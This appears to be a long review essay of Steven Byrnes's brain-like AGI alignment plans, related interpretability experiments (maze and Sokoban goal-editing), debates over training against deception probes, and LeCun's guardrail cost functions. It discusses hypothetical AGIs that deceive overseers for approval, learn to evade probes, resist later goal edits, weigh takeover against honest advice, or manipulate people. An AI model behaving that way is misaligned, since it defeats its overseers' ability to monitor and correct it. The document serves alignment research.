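Sympathy Reward produces a desire for one outcome, that people feel good. An agent with no other social drive would be ruthless in Byrnes's sense, and might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. He relies on Approval Reward to prevent this. People can get a little Approval Reward just by imagining how a friend would react, and he guesses that some do so 10,000 times a day. Over the years, this habit leads them to see themselves as honest or helpful, and they take pride in living up to that image when nobody is watching.

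This pride differs from wanting to be popular. Byrnes points out that people can care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character without trying to brainwash the cartoon character into liking them. AI researchers call an agent approval-directed if it chooses each action by whether an overseer would approve of it, rather than by the action's consequences. Byrnes cites pride as evidence that a brain trained by reward can acquire such motives. He expects people's other desires to remain outcome-directed, and he wants the same mixture in an AGI.

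### Rewards that depend on thoughts

In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world. Nearly all reward functions in RL research are behaviorist, although a few, such as curiosity rewards, depend on the agent's internal state. Like human ratings, behaviorist penalties can teach an agent merely to avoid getting caught.

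Byrnes thinks human social drives avoid this problem because they respond to thoughts. If someone realizes an hour after a conversation that a confusing remark was a compliment, they feel the pleasure then, although nothing has happened in the outside world. He illustrates the difference with a thought experiment in which a supernatural being offers him a series of secret bargains. On the first day, he can save 100,000 people from HIV by putting a speck of dust in a distant alien's eye, and he accepts. Each day the bargain gets worse. By the tenth day, he would have to destroy a planet of billions of peaceful aliens to get his wife a small bubble tea, and he refuses.

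An AGI with a behaviorist reward that got away with small violations and profited from them would learn that undetected violations are good and go on to larger ones. Byrnes, by contrast, stops because believing that the aliens are suffering is unpleasant in itself, even though nobody will ever find out.

For this to last, the predictors must feed into the reward. If the brain penalized only the sight of a spider, people would learn to avoid the penalty by closing their eyes. When the predictors also contribute to the reward, the thought of a nearby spider keeps producing a penalty, so the fear persists. The thought of a friend suffering far away stays unpleasant for the same reason.

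This design creates its own loophole, because an agent can avoid the penalty by avoiding the thought. *Social drives 1* describes how people do this by looking away from suffering, persuading themselves that the sufferer is fine, or coming to see the sufferer as an enemy, as unimportant or as hardly a person. Byrnes finds it more surprising that people ever pay attention, which he attributes partly to Approval Reward, since people like to think of themselves as compassionate.

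In an online exchange with Byrnes, one critic suggested that an AGI might avoid a penalty more subtly, by learning to think in a format that the reward function fails to recognize. Byrnes accepted the risk but replied that human brains keep such evasions within tolerable limits. This offers some reassurance, but much less for an AGI that can rewrite itself, since human brains cannot.

### The evidence from neuroscience

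Byrnes is sure of the two subsystems, the innate detectors and the predictors. He feels fairly good about the steps involving attention and empathy, but calls the specific social circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best".

The evidence for the broad division is suggestive. Asterisk cites a 2023 study in *Nature* by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types is in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. The theory predicts this, because a hard-wired system needs many specialized parts, while a learning system can repeat a few. The finding does not show that these cell types compute rewards. Experiments on particular circuits come closer to showing this. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company.

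Songbirds are the clearest example of a reward that depends on something the animal has learned. A young bird memorizes an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the memory. These error signals are suppressed when the bird is singing to a potential mate rather than practising. The genes could not have specified the older bird's song, so the reward must draw on learned information. But comparing a note with a memory is much simpler than recognizing another animal's feelings.

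The evidence on empathy itself is thin. In a 2014 experiment by Bartal and colleagues, rats freed only the restrained rats they were friendly towards. Byrnes cites this in support of his circuit but admits that a simpler mechanism would explain it, such as an innate reward for hearing another rat squeak happily. USC Dornsife reports an experiment in which people who received rewards when someone else was happy came to care more about that person, even after the rewards stopped. This fits Byrnes's guess that people who bring good things come to count as friends.

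It also fits a rival theory by Beren Millidge, who also connects neuroscience with AI alignment. Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy is a natural by-product of learning from reward, so evolution didn't need to produce a special circuit for it. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes replies that one's own pain and another person's are not very similar, and that brains easily learn different feelings even about similar things, such as tofu and feta. He concludes that a brain that learned only from its own pain would soon stop reacting to other people's. If Millidge is right, an AGI might acquire some empathy without anyone designing it, and the default outcome would be less bleak than Byrnes expects.

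Norms are another point of dispute. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a dedicated psychological system for learning a community's rules, obeying them and punishing people who break them. Byrnes attributes all three largely to Approval Reward. One reader objected that punishing rule-breakers wins approval only where people already see punishment as a sign of good values, so approval cannot explain how the practice began. Byrnes answered that people first get angry at those who make their own lives worse. In his account, onlookers then learn to read anger at liars as a sign that someone values honesty, and after that punishing liars wins approval. If there is a separate norm system, an AGI with only Byrnes's two drives might lack part of what makes people follow rules.

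Byrnes thinks the dispute over whether the brain does reinforcement learning is largely about definitions. Some of the brain mechanisms in his theory may not exist. He can only guess where the person signal is, and he knows of no study that has found the cells that would mark someone as a friend or an enemy. He also revises his ideas often. In 2024 he abandoned his view that people want approval mainly from those they admire, and proposed that they want it from anyone whose company feels important. In June 2026 he added a note to his earlier essay *Valence & Liking / Admiring* warning that very little of it was still worth reading.

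A connectome, a complete map of a brain's wiring, would make the theory easier to test. Researchers could start from the cells that detect faces, follow their connections and test each target as a candidate for the person signal. Byrnes wrote in 2024 that a full mouse connectome could be only years away, and that a human one could be finished before AGI with enough funding. In the July notes, he says that deriving a working model of human emotions from a human connectome would still take "a ton of interpretative labor". According to Asterisk, any results will probably require large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years. If AGI arrives sooner, programmers will have to use a largely untested theory.

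Byrnes next wants to explain differences in personality by differences in the strength of innate drives, which requires no new brain data. He is interested in this because some people are much more honest or considerate than others, and an AGI should resemble the more honest and considerate people. A commenter warned that little research links personality to genes or neuroscience, so Byrnes may have to start almost from scratch.

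### Three ingredients for an AGI

Even if the theory is right, an exact copy of human social drives might lead to different behaviour in an AGI, because the AGI would not grow up in a human body, in a human family or at human speed.

The plan first needs a set of concepts for human emotions that the reward code can recognize. Programmers might give the AGI emotions of its own and copy the brain's method of reading them. Or they could let it watch many hours of video of people until it forms such concepts, then find and label them in its network. Byrnes leans towards the second approach, although programmers would have to decide when to stop updating the labels as the AGI's ideas change. He thinks writing the concepts by hand would fail, because the hard part is connecting each emotion to all the sights, sounds and situations that go with it. Nobody has a detailed model of human emotions,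 which would help with any approach.

The second is that the AGI must apply these concepts when it encounters or thinks about people. Ordinary machine learning can already supply face and speech detectors in place of innate ones. The programmers should probably also reward the AGI for paying attention to people. Byrnes would tune the detectors to humans, not animals, and he expects the AGI to treat animals well to the extent that people want it to.

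Finally, the AGI's thoughts about people's feelings must produce reward. Video could provide Sympathy Reward but not Approval Reward, because the people on screen aren't reacting to the AGI. Approval Reward would require live conversation, in which someone gives the AGI a problem and is pleased with its answer. The programmers could choose whose approval counts by training a classifier to recognize those people.

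Byrnes proposes these steps largely because he can't think of any others, and he reports no experiments with them. Researchers could test some of them now on a small scale, for instance by checking whether an agent that forms its own concept of a person's distress can learn to respond to distress it only infers. Success in such a test would not show that the drives would work in an agent clever enough to manipulate people.

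### Two routes to pride in honesty

Approval Reward does not determine what an agent will be proud of. Byrnes describes two ways a man named Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur. On the "person-first" route, Bob's friends and idols admire wine experts, so he becomes one. On the "desire-first" route, Bob loves wine, so he is drawn to people who talk about it with enthusiasm and comes to admire them. These people would admire a connoisseur, so he feels proud when he becomes one.

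Byrnes distrusts the person-first route, although it looks easier to engineer. Suppose the programmers make an AGI want the approval of a scrupulously honest man called Hugh. Honest actions please Hugh, but actions that only look honest please him too, so the AGI is likely to learn to make a good impression. It is likely to learn this first, because Hugh's immediate reaction, which the AGI is already learning to predict, depends on how an answer comes across. The AGI would then be willing to lie to Hugh for praise.

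Byrnes would start instead from an innate dislike of confusion and delight in understanding. These drives are harmless but useless for safety on their own, since any capable agent has reasons to avoid confusion. With Approval Reward added, the AGI should come to admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and then take pride in doing so itself. Byrnes explains his own scruples about honesty this way and admits he may like the idea partly because it is familiar.

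A second mechanism may also exist, in which excitement about an idea spills over into a sense that other people will enjoy it. Byrnes is unsure how this works. If it depends on a mistaken belief that everyone shares one's interests, a smart AGI will soon correct the belief, and the motive may disappear. If it is a form of crosstalk between thoughts, the motive could persist as the AGI learns more.

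Byrnes concedes that nobody who knew about algorithms but not about humans would invent such a roundabout scheme. Arguing with himself as a pessimist, he compares it to a Rube Goldberg machine and doubts that it would survive new technology or self-modification. As an optimist, he hopes that it only looks convoluted and is a special case of some simpler principle that researchers have yet to find.

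### An adviser that wants the truth

In the July notes, Byrnes suggests using these drives to build what he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It would have read-only access to books and websites, and would work out what people should do about the danger that someone builds an uncontrollable superintelligence. It would then discuss the options with people, who would make the decisions. He wants it to be disagreeable because an agreeable adviser would drop an important point when its listeners got annoyed.

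Byrnes prefers this plan because it compares well on three requirements. Programmers must know how to instil the motive, the resulting AGI must help end the danger within months, and people must be willing to go along with it. He considers the plan strongest on the third, since even people who dismiss the risk of extinction might consult an honest adviser about the future. But he writes that he hates the plan and expects it to fail, and favors it only because the alternatives seem worse.

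The adviser could be wrong, or people could ignore it when it is right. Byrnes believes that protecting the world will take some drastic and unpopular step, and he does not expect people to take it just because an AGI recommends it. A record of accurate forecasts or mathematical discoveries would make the AGI more credible. Great persuasive skill would also help, but would be disastrous if the AGI's motives were wrong. The AGI must also care enough about the future to work on the right problems, but not so much that it escapes to solve them itself.

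One alternative is an assistant that wants to help people with whatever they are doing. Byrnes thinks it would flatter people if it cared about their immediate approval, and brainwash them if it cared about their eventual approval. If it took pride in being helpful as most people understand the word, it would still be too polite to press an unwelcome point. Another alternative is an AGI that protects the world on its own authority. It would not have to persuade anyone, but the outcome would depend entirely on whether it had good values. His best idea for giving it good values is to give it modified human drives and hope that this works.

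A commenter proposed making the AGI risk-averse instead of giving it social drives, so that it would always prefer a modest, guaranteed payment to attempting a takeover. Byrnes replied with an example in which a takeover attempt has a 50 percent chance of giving the AGI everything it wants and otherwise ruins it. The AGI could instead give honest advice on preventing a rival superintelligence, but this earns it a payment and saves it from ruin only if people follow the advice. If the chance of that is below 50 percent, honest advice is worse for the AGI than takeover, however much it dislikes risk. It might prefer to give pleasing but useless advice and collect the payment before disaster strikes.

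The commenter answered that people could let the AGI carry out its plans without asking for approval, which would make success much more likely. Byrnes responded that an AGI with that much freedom could take what it wanted without any risk. His example depends on his view that people will probably reject good advice, but it shows that caution alone does not make an adviser honest.

### Three ways the drives could fail

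The AGI might care about the wrong beings. People's detectors reliably respond to relatives and ignore bacteria, but people differ about flies. In her 2009 review of brain-imaging studies, *From Dehumanization and Objectification, to Rehumanization*, the psychologist Susan Fiske writes that empathy depends on first recognizing the other as human and assuming there is a mind. An AGI that failed at this step could be as indifferent to people as people are to bacteria. If it applied the step too widely, it could spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Programmers can check a face detector against millions of pictures, but they cannot check how the AGI will judge uploaded minds or other beings that do not exist yet. A commenter added that the AGI might recognize everyone as a person but care less about those who are geographically or ideologically distant.

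Byrnes's second worry is that decency may depend on a balance of power. When he is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence could be certain that it would never get caught. If it wanted admiration, it could alter people's brains to make them adore it.

On reflection, Byrnes thinks he is honest because he cares about being honest, not because he fears exposure. He dreads getting caught in a lie even when the other person would not mind, yet he is happy to annoy people by disagreeing with them in public when he is confident that he is right. He concludes that such a motive can survive a large imbalance of power if it develops in the right way, as on the desire-first route. He also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who he thinks stayed "pretty sane and humble" through 30 years of great power.

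This is weak support for the plan's most important assumption, since it consists of one man's introspection and the example of one politician who, as Byrnes notes, never had absolute power. A commenter also suggested that someone confident of being right may expect others to agree eventually, in which case the desire for approval still motivates them.

Finally, the desire for good outcomes might gradually override the pride in good conduct. Suppose an AGI wants everyone to feel bliss but is too proud of respecting social norms to drug people against their will. It could shift the norms slightly each year until they allowed forced drugging. Byrnes replies that an AGI proud of respecting people would foresee the result and object. Human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a single dominant AGI could plan ahead.

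He also argues that some intermediate strength of Sympathy Reward must be workable, since a very weak one would have no effect and a very strong one would overwhelm every other motive. He does not know what that strength is. The argument also does not establish how wide the workable range is, or whether a setting that is safe for an early AGI remains safe once the AGI can invent new ways of making people happy.

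### Whether human values extrapolate

Even an AGI with human drives might reach conclusions that people would reject. In the exchange mentioned above, the critic argued that human values include what people would want if they became much wiser, and that the reward function does not determine what that would be. Of two people with identical innate drives, one may come to value happy minds of every kind, including simulated ones, while the other values only happy people of flesh and blood. Nothing in ordinary life would correct either of them. An AGI whose values match people's at ordinary intelligence could therefore develop different values as it thinks further, because it might answer such philosophical questions differently.

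Byrnes disputes part of this because he thinks innate drives can respond to abstract beliefs. For example, merely believing that a computer program is suffering could trigger Sympathy Reward. But the drive would not determine whether the AGI believes that programs can suffer, or how it weighs their suffering against other goods.

More broadly, Byrnes answers that the first task is to build an AGI that does not scheme against people or seize power, and that the critic's problem comes after that. He argues that the proposals he criticizes fail even at the first task. Many alignment researchers expect that such an AGI would be helpful enough to check with people before doing anything irreversible, and could then help with the subtler questions. Byrnes has said he is not sure whether to believe this.

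## Planting chosen desires in an agent that has already learned concepts

Social drives would act through the reward function, and the AGI would form its own desires from there. Byrnes's second plan is to write a desire directly into the critic. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023), he called this the least bad plan he knew of. He could not say whether it would lead to a good future, meaning one much better than the present but not necessarily the best possible.

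### Writing a value into the critic

The plan starts from an oddity of human motivation. When someone's idol raves about the moon, the fan may start collecting moon cards, volunteer for a lunar mission and be horrified by a plot to blow the moon up. The moon is neither an action nor an outcome, so it is hard to say what it would mean for the moon to be good, yet people value it all the same. Byrnes thinks this ability is part of the brain's learning algorithm and that an AGI's critic could plausibly have it too. In his simplified model, the critic scores a thought by adding up the values of the concepts in it:

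$$V(\text{thought}) \approx \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the value of a concept and $w_i$ is how strongly the thought involves it. Suppose the thought of a moon poster involves the moon with weight 0.5 and posters with weight 0.3, and its other concepts have no value to the fan. If the moon and posters are each worth 1, the thought scores 0.8. After the idol raises the moon's value to 10, the thought scores 5.3.

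Programmers would do the same to an AGI on purpose. They would let it learn about the world until it had a concept of, say, human flourishing, which it would need to understand people who use the phrase. They would then find the pattern of network activity that represents this concept and set the critic to assign that pattern a very high value. To be safe, they might set the value of everything else to zero.

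To find the pattern, programmers could show the AGI videos and record which parts of its network become active when someone says "human flourishing". But those parts might represent a person saying the words, or a person saying them in a video. Byrnes would therefore use interpretability methods to work out what the candidate pattern represents, for example by studying when it is active and what it connects to. The AGI must also understand that the world is real and videos are not. Teaching it this might require a robot body, and developers in a race may not want to wait for that.

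The edit has to come after the AGI understands the concept but before it is able and willing to copy itself or disguise its thoughts. Byrnes hopes there will be such a gap. Programmers could improve their chances of making the edit in time by keeping the AGI in a sealed environment and at first training it only to predict, without any reward.

An AGI that values only flourishing might neglect to charge its battery. In principle it could reason that charging serves flourishing, but no real agent can work out every useful habit from scratch. Byrnes thinks the brain solves this by passing some of the value of an end to whatever repeatedly serves it, and an AGI could do the same while its old values faded. But the code wouldn't mark which values belong to means and which to ends, so the AGI might one day decide that it cares about the means themselves. Byrnes is hopeful because a means receives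 less value than the end it serves.

He is more confident that the AGI would not trick itself into believing that people are flourishing. It would judge that plan by its current values, and deceiving itself would do nothing for actual people. Similarly, someone who loves the moon does not want to be convinced that the moon is a paper circle taped to the ceiling.

### Selecting a goal instead of rewarding behaviour

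Byrnes's colleague Seth Herd treats the plan as one of a wider group of similar approaches. In *Goals selected from learned knowledge* (2024), he compares training by reward to teaching an alien the meaning of kindness by showing it examples. The alien might conclude that the examples are about charity, and think badly of charity. A teacher who could read the alien's mind could instead wait until it thought of kindness, then signal "that!".

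Herd argues that this turns the problem of creating a goal into one of choosing among concepts the system already has. Those concepts should be good, because a system that learns by prediction gets detailed corrections from everything it observes, while a reward is a single number. He also points out that parents cannot attach value directly to a child's concepts. A boy who hears that hitting is wrong may care only because his mother said it, whereas a programmer could attach a negative value to hitting itself. One reader objected that reward training also selects among concepts the system has learned. Herd agreed and suggested that "explicit goal selection" might have been a better name.

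John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) describes a similar approach. Wentworth assumes that a trained AI contains a general search process that can serve many goals. Researchers would find that process and the concept they want the AI to pursue, then connect the two. Byrnes expects this to be easier in brain-like AGI, because its source code would already separate the critic from the world model, and programmers would know where to write the value.

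Herd and Byrnes disagree about which concept to choose. Herd favours something like "do what I mean, and check with me", because it is simpler than human flourishing and lets people correct their mistakes later. Byrnes thinks this would be hard in practice, because programmers would have to catch the AGI being sincerely helpful to find the pattern for "I am being helpful", and an AGI that helps for ulterior motives behaves the same way. By contrast, an AGI can learn about human flourishing just by watching people.

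Researchers need to be able to correct mistakes because the first edit is unlikely to be the last. Wentworth expects researchers would have to repeat the retargeting regularly, and Herd would practise on systems below human ability, where a failed attempt does little harm. But a more capable AGI might resist a second edit, for the same reason that Turner's trash-collecting robot might stop its owners from changing what it wants.

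### When a concept stops giving an answer

Suppose programmers overcome Byrnes's obstacle and attach a value of 10 to the concept "being helpful". In this AGI, the concept consists of four associations: doing what people ask, respecting their way of life, leaving them better off and telling them the truth. When someone wants a printer fixed, fixing it fits all four, so the plan scores the full 10.

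Then an unhappy religious fundamentalist asks for help in strengthening his faith. The AGI believes that his faith is false and is making him miserable, and it knows an argument that would change his mind. Byrnes uses a case like this to show that "helpful" can lack a definite meaning. Strengthening the man's faith fits the first two associations, and arguing him out of it fits the other two. If the associations have weights of 0.30, 0.22, 0.28 and 0.20, strengthening his faith scores 5.2 and arguing him out of it scores 4.8, so the AGI helps him strengthen his faith.

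Suppose the AGI then reads a thousand memoirs by people who are glad they left strict sects. It comes to associate helping less with doing what people ask, which falls to 0.24, and more with leaving them better off, which rises to 0.34. Destroying the man's faith now scores 5.4, against 4.6 for the alternative, so the AGI sets about doing it, even though the critic still gives "being helpful" a value of 10. Testing whether the AGI fixes printers would not have revealed the change, because fixing one scores 10 under either set of weights.

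The researcher Stuart Armstrong uses the term "concept extrapolation" for the problem of how a concept should apply to cases unlike those that formed it. New technology would produce many such cases, and the AGI could produce more just by thinking. Byrnes doesn't know how the AGI would resolve them. It might form a preference more or less at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace the confused concept with new ones, which would start with no value and leave the AGI indifferent.

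One remedy is to keep correcting the AGI, for instance by having people label its answers as helpful or unhelpful, but this leads to a dilemma that Byrnes describes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. If the labels keep updating the AGI's desires, those desires drift towards whatever earns a good label, which in new situations will differ from what the labellers intended. If the updates stop, the old desires lose their meaning because the AGI's understanding of the world keeps changing, as happened with "being helpful" in the example.

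He also describes a dilemma about values in general. Programmers could lock in the judgment that torture is bad, but a fixed list of such judgments rules out moral progress and may fail when the world changes radically. If they lock in nothing, they cannot predict what the AGI will want after it invents new technologies and rethinks its ideas.

Byrnes finds all four options unacceptable, and says he kept rejecting plans because of one side of a dilemma, then rejecting their replacements because of the other. He now thinks both dilemmas are facts of life that human societies would face even if AGI were impossible. If he must choose, he mostly prefers to keep updating and leave values open, because that is how people already live. This preference counts against planting a desire and then protecting it from change. He adds that an AGI could use foresight to preserve the values that matter to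 it. This is reassuring only if its values are good to begin with.

The dilemmas would matter less if programmers could plant a concept that would stay precise in every future an AGI could bring about. Byrnes knows of no such concept that would also be safe for an AGI to pursue single-mindedly and would help protect the world from other AGIs.

### Finding and editing goals inside trained agents

To plant a desire, researchers need to read and change an agent's goals, and watching its behaviour is not enough. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that behaviour can identify a goal only under strong assumptions, for example that the agent always chooses the best action and that the observer can design the agent's surroundings.

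*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a project supervised by Alex Turner, was an early attempt to look inside one of the networks from the research on goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues had trained the network to find cheese in a maze, always placing the cheese in the top right-hand corner region. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues first tried to predict which it would do. Using three distances, such as the one from the cheese to the corner, they were right in 82.4 percent of mazes, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing the cheese.

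They then examined a layer about halfway through the network, which has 128 channels, each a grid of numbers that roughly maps onto the maze. They identified 11 channels by eye that were active where the cheese was. To test them, they replaced the numbers in those channels with numbers from another maze. The network's preferred move at the fork between the paths to the cheese and the corner changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place.

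Raising a single number out of 32,768 was often enough to send the agent to a location the researchers chose. The average probability, per step, of moving directly towards the target was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These figures are not success rates. At 0.695 per step, an agent would have less than a 3 percent chance of following a ten-step path exactly, although it might still reach the target by a less direct route. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers had not found.

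These edits probably did not change what the agent wanted. Raising a number in a cheese channel seems to change where the agent believes the cheese is. Mini and colleagues also subtracted the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese. This made the agent seek cheese less, but they found that it often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding the same difference did not make the agent seek cheese more. Byrnes's plan needs an edit that changes how much the agent values something without changing its beliefs.

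Researchers have had more success with plans. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and one bad push can make the level unsolvable. The agent has no built-in planner or world model. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the agent's internal activity to predict how the agent would later step onto each square and which way it would push a box off that square. Together, the predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. The routes improved when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, which is consistent with the agent using the time to search.

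To check that the agent was acting on these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the agent's activity to mark the short route as one it would never take and to point it down the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the longer route. They tried this on 200 levels of each of two types, editing each of the network's three layers in turn:

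| What the edit changed | Success with trained probes | Success with random probes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own route | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| The route of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

This result shows that an agent with no planner in its code can still form a plan that researchers can read. That bears on the worry that the most capable agents might act without explicit plans, leaving nothing for a safety system to check. But Bush and colleagues knew what to look for, because a Sokoban plan consists of moves between squares. They also changed only the agent's route, not its goal of getting boxes onto targets.

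More recent research studies language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* extracts plans from the internal activity of these agents as they navigate an environment. The field remains far from what Byrnes's plan requires. In November 2026, *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* described existing work on agents that make a series of decisions as limited to toy environments or static settings. Neither the maze experiment nor the Sokoban one edited a critic, and a concept like human flourishing doesn't correspond to a position on a grid.

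### Using interpretability during training

Programmers could also let an interpretability tool influence the reward throughout training, rather than editing a desire once. For example, they could reduce the reward whenever a probe detects deceptive thoughts. Many safety researchers consider this a serious mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI risk, warned in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces bad thoughts that are harder to detect. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls this kind of training "the most forbidden technique", because it ruins the tool people need to detect a model's misbehavior.

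*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026) explains how training can stop a probe from detecting cheating while the cheating continues. Cheating on a task may involve circuits all over a network, but a probe detects only one particular pattern. A slight shift in that pattern can make the probe fail, and training can produce that shift much faster than it can rebuild the circuits.

In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (February 2026), Byrnes accepts this argument for language models, unless interpretability improves enough to detect every bad thought. But he thinks the human brain already does something similar, since its social rewards depend on what a person believes, and does so without the problem the argument predicts.

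In his view, the brain can base reward on its own thoughts because prediction errors correct its beliefs, while reward changes only its desires. Suppose an AGI built like this has a deceptive thought and a probe lowers its reward. The critic learns to rate such thoughts lower, but the penalty does not directly reshape the beliefs that the probe reads. In a language model, the same training adjusts everything at once, including what the probe reads.

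A week or so later, Byrnes corrected himself. The AGI might already have two deceptive plans, only one of which sets off the probe. The other would earn more reward, so the AGI would choose it more often. The AGI could also learn to evade the probe gradually, through plans that set it off a little less each time. He still considers the design much less hopeless than the version for language models, because reward would not directly create undetectable plans.

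One reader suggested imitating this separation in ordinary networks by letting the probe's penalty change only the parameters responsible for desires. The reader acknowledged that nobody knows whether such parameters exist or how to create them without making the network less capable. Byrnes does not think the human version is very robust either, since people find ways around their own social reactions.

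### Why Byrnes now prefers social drives

By July 2026, Byrnes was "much more pessimistic" about planting desires than about social drives. He had given his main reasons in *My AGI safety research*, a review of his work in 2025. A planted desire fits badly with an agent that never stops learning, because the agent's concepts will keep changing. The agent would also be unlike any person or animal that has ever existed, so nobody could use experience to guess how it might go wrong. He does not think social drives are safe either, chiefly because they may depend on a balance of power and other conditions of human life. He now sees the two plans as points on a spectrum, defined by how much the reward function keeps shaping the agent's desires, and he dislikes the whole spectrum.

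Byrnes prefers social drives partly because he thinks people misjudge how easily concepts such as "flourishing" and "helpful" extend to new cases. In his view, these words largely mean "good". When people ask whether some strange future would count as human flourishing, they imagine it from several angles and notice how they feel about it. The concept seems to extend smoothly because they are relying on their own innate reactions. An AGI with a planted desire would have the concept without those reactions, so Byrnes expects it to make mistakes that people would find blatant. An AGI with something like Sympathy Reward would have reactions of its own to consult.

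Critics answer that language models already judge strange moral cases well without any innate drives. Byrnes replies that those cases are not really new to the models, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. This is a fair point about existing stories, but it also means an AGI that had read them would start with a richer concept of flourishing than his argument suggests.

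Another critic doubts that innate reactions extend to new cases any better, arguing that for most of history people lived alongside slaves and felt little compassion for them, although they had the same drives as people today. The critic thinks much of what is best in modern morality comes from culture and argument, and that an AGI could learn these from books, so the task is to make it care about what it has learned. Byrnes agrees that innate drives pull people in several directions and may not determine which values they end up with. But he thinks people absorb their culture because innate drives make them want to, especially when it comes from people they admire. An AGI without such drives could know everything about human morality but have no reason to act on it unless the planted desire held.

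## Yann LeCun's planning agents with hard-coded guardrails

Yann LeCun would also build safety into the reward function, which he writes as a cost, but he expects this to be much easier than Byrnes does. He would hard-wire guardrails into the cost function before the agent learns anything, and nothing could change them afterwards. The agent would plan its actions within those limits. He described the design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), a position paper he wrote while at Meta. Most of the paper is about how to train the world model, and only one sentence mentions "safety guardrails". LeCun has added some of the missing detail in later talks and posts.

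### The modules of the 2022 design

Suppose a household robot has to clear a dinner table. The configurator sets up the other modules for that task. The perception module turns camera images into an estimate of the state of the room. The actor and the world model then plan much as they do in other model-based agents. The cost module gives each predicted state a number, which LeCun compares to discomfort, and the actor looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost. A short-term memory stores states and their costs, which are later used to train the critic.

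Engineers call this method model-predictive control, and LeCun recommends it as a replacement for RL. He would keep RL only for correcting the world model or the critic when a plan's outcome differs from the prediction. Dawid and LeCun (2023) explain how the method differs from RL in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*. The cost function is known and every module is differentiable, so the agent can calculate how a small change in any action would change the cost without trying the action in reality. Byrnes still classes the design as model-based RL, but the label matters little for safety.

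The world model predicts an abstract description of the future instead of every pixel, an approach LeCun calls a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). In the hierarchical version, H-JEPA, the agent plans at several levels. For a trip from New York to Paris, the top level might plan to reach the airport and catch a plane, while a lower level works out how to get down to the street and find a taxi.

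The cost module has two halves. The intrinsic cost is fixed, and the critic learns to predict what the intrinsic cost will be later. Each half is a weighted sum of simpler terms:

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\,\mathrm{IC}_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{TC}_j(s)$$

Here $\mathrm{IC}_i$ are the intrinsic terms, $\mathrm{TC}_j$ are the critic's trainable terms, and the configurator sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$ for the current task. For a robot, LeCun suggests intrinsic terms for overloaded joints, extreme heat and a low battery, along with curiosity and some social drives, such as enjoying praise and finding human pain unpleasant. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds a term for violating hard-coded behavioural constraints. LeCun insists that neither learning nor outside interference may alter the intrinsic cost, because the agent could otherwise drift towards bad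 behaviour. Culture and social norms would act on the critic, so the agent would have to learn them.

The robot can also act without planning. In what LeCun calls Mode-1, a trained policy maps the perceived state directly to an action, without using the world model or the cost. Because planning is slow and the agent has only one world model to plan with, LeCun would have it work out a new skill by planning, then train a policy to reproduce the resulting actions. This leaves a gap in the safety case, because guardrails can rule out bad plans but Mode-1 doesn't produce a plan. The robot's safety in that mode depends on what its policy has learned.

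### How a guardrail changes the choice of plan

In a 2024 lecture at Harvard, *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun divided the cost into a task objective, which measures how far the final state is from the goal, and guardrail objectives, which apply to every state along the way. With a weight on the guardrails, the agent looks for the actions $a_0, \dots, a_{T-1}$ that minimize

$$C_{\text{task}}(s_T) + w \sum_{t=1}^{T} G(s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = \mathrm{Pred}(s_t, a_t)$$

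where $\mathrm{Pred}$ is the world model, $s_t$ is the state it predicts after $t$ steps, $G$ is the guardrail cost and $w$ is its weight.

Suppose the robot is carrying a kitchen knife to the sink while a guest stands nearby. Under plan X, the robot swings the knife past the guest and clears the whole table, with a task cost of 2 and a guardrail cost of 3. Under plan Y, it waits for the guest to move and leaves the table half cleared, with a task cost of 9 and a guardrail cost of 0. X scores 2 + 3$w$ and Y scores 9, so the robot picks X whenever $w$ is below 7/3.

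A designer could set $w$ much higher, but with any finite weight, a large enough saving in task cost can still outweigh breaking the rule. At a weight of 10, a plan with a task cost of 1 and a guardrail cost of 0.5 scores 6 and beats Y. The designer could instead impose a hard constraint, so that the robot minimizes the task cost alone but considers only plans with $G(s_t) = 0$ at every step. This excludes X, however useful X would be. It can also leave the robot with no permitted plan in a crowded kitchen, so the designer needs a safe default. The robot could stop, but stopping is not safe for a car on a motorway.

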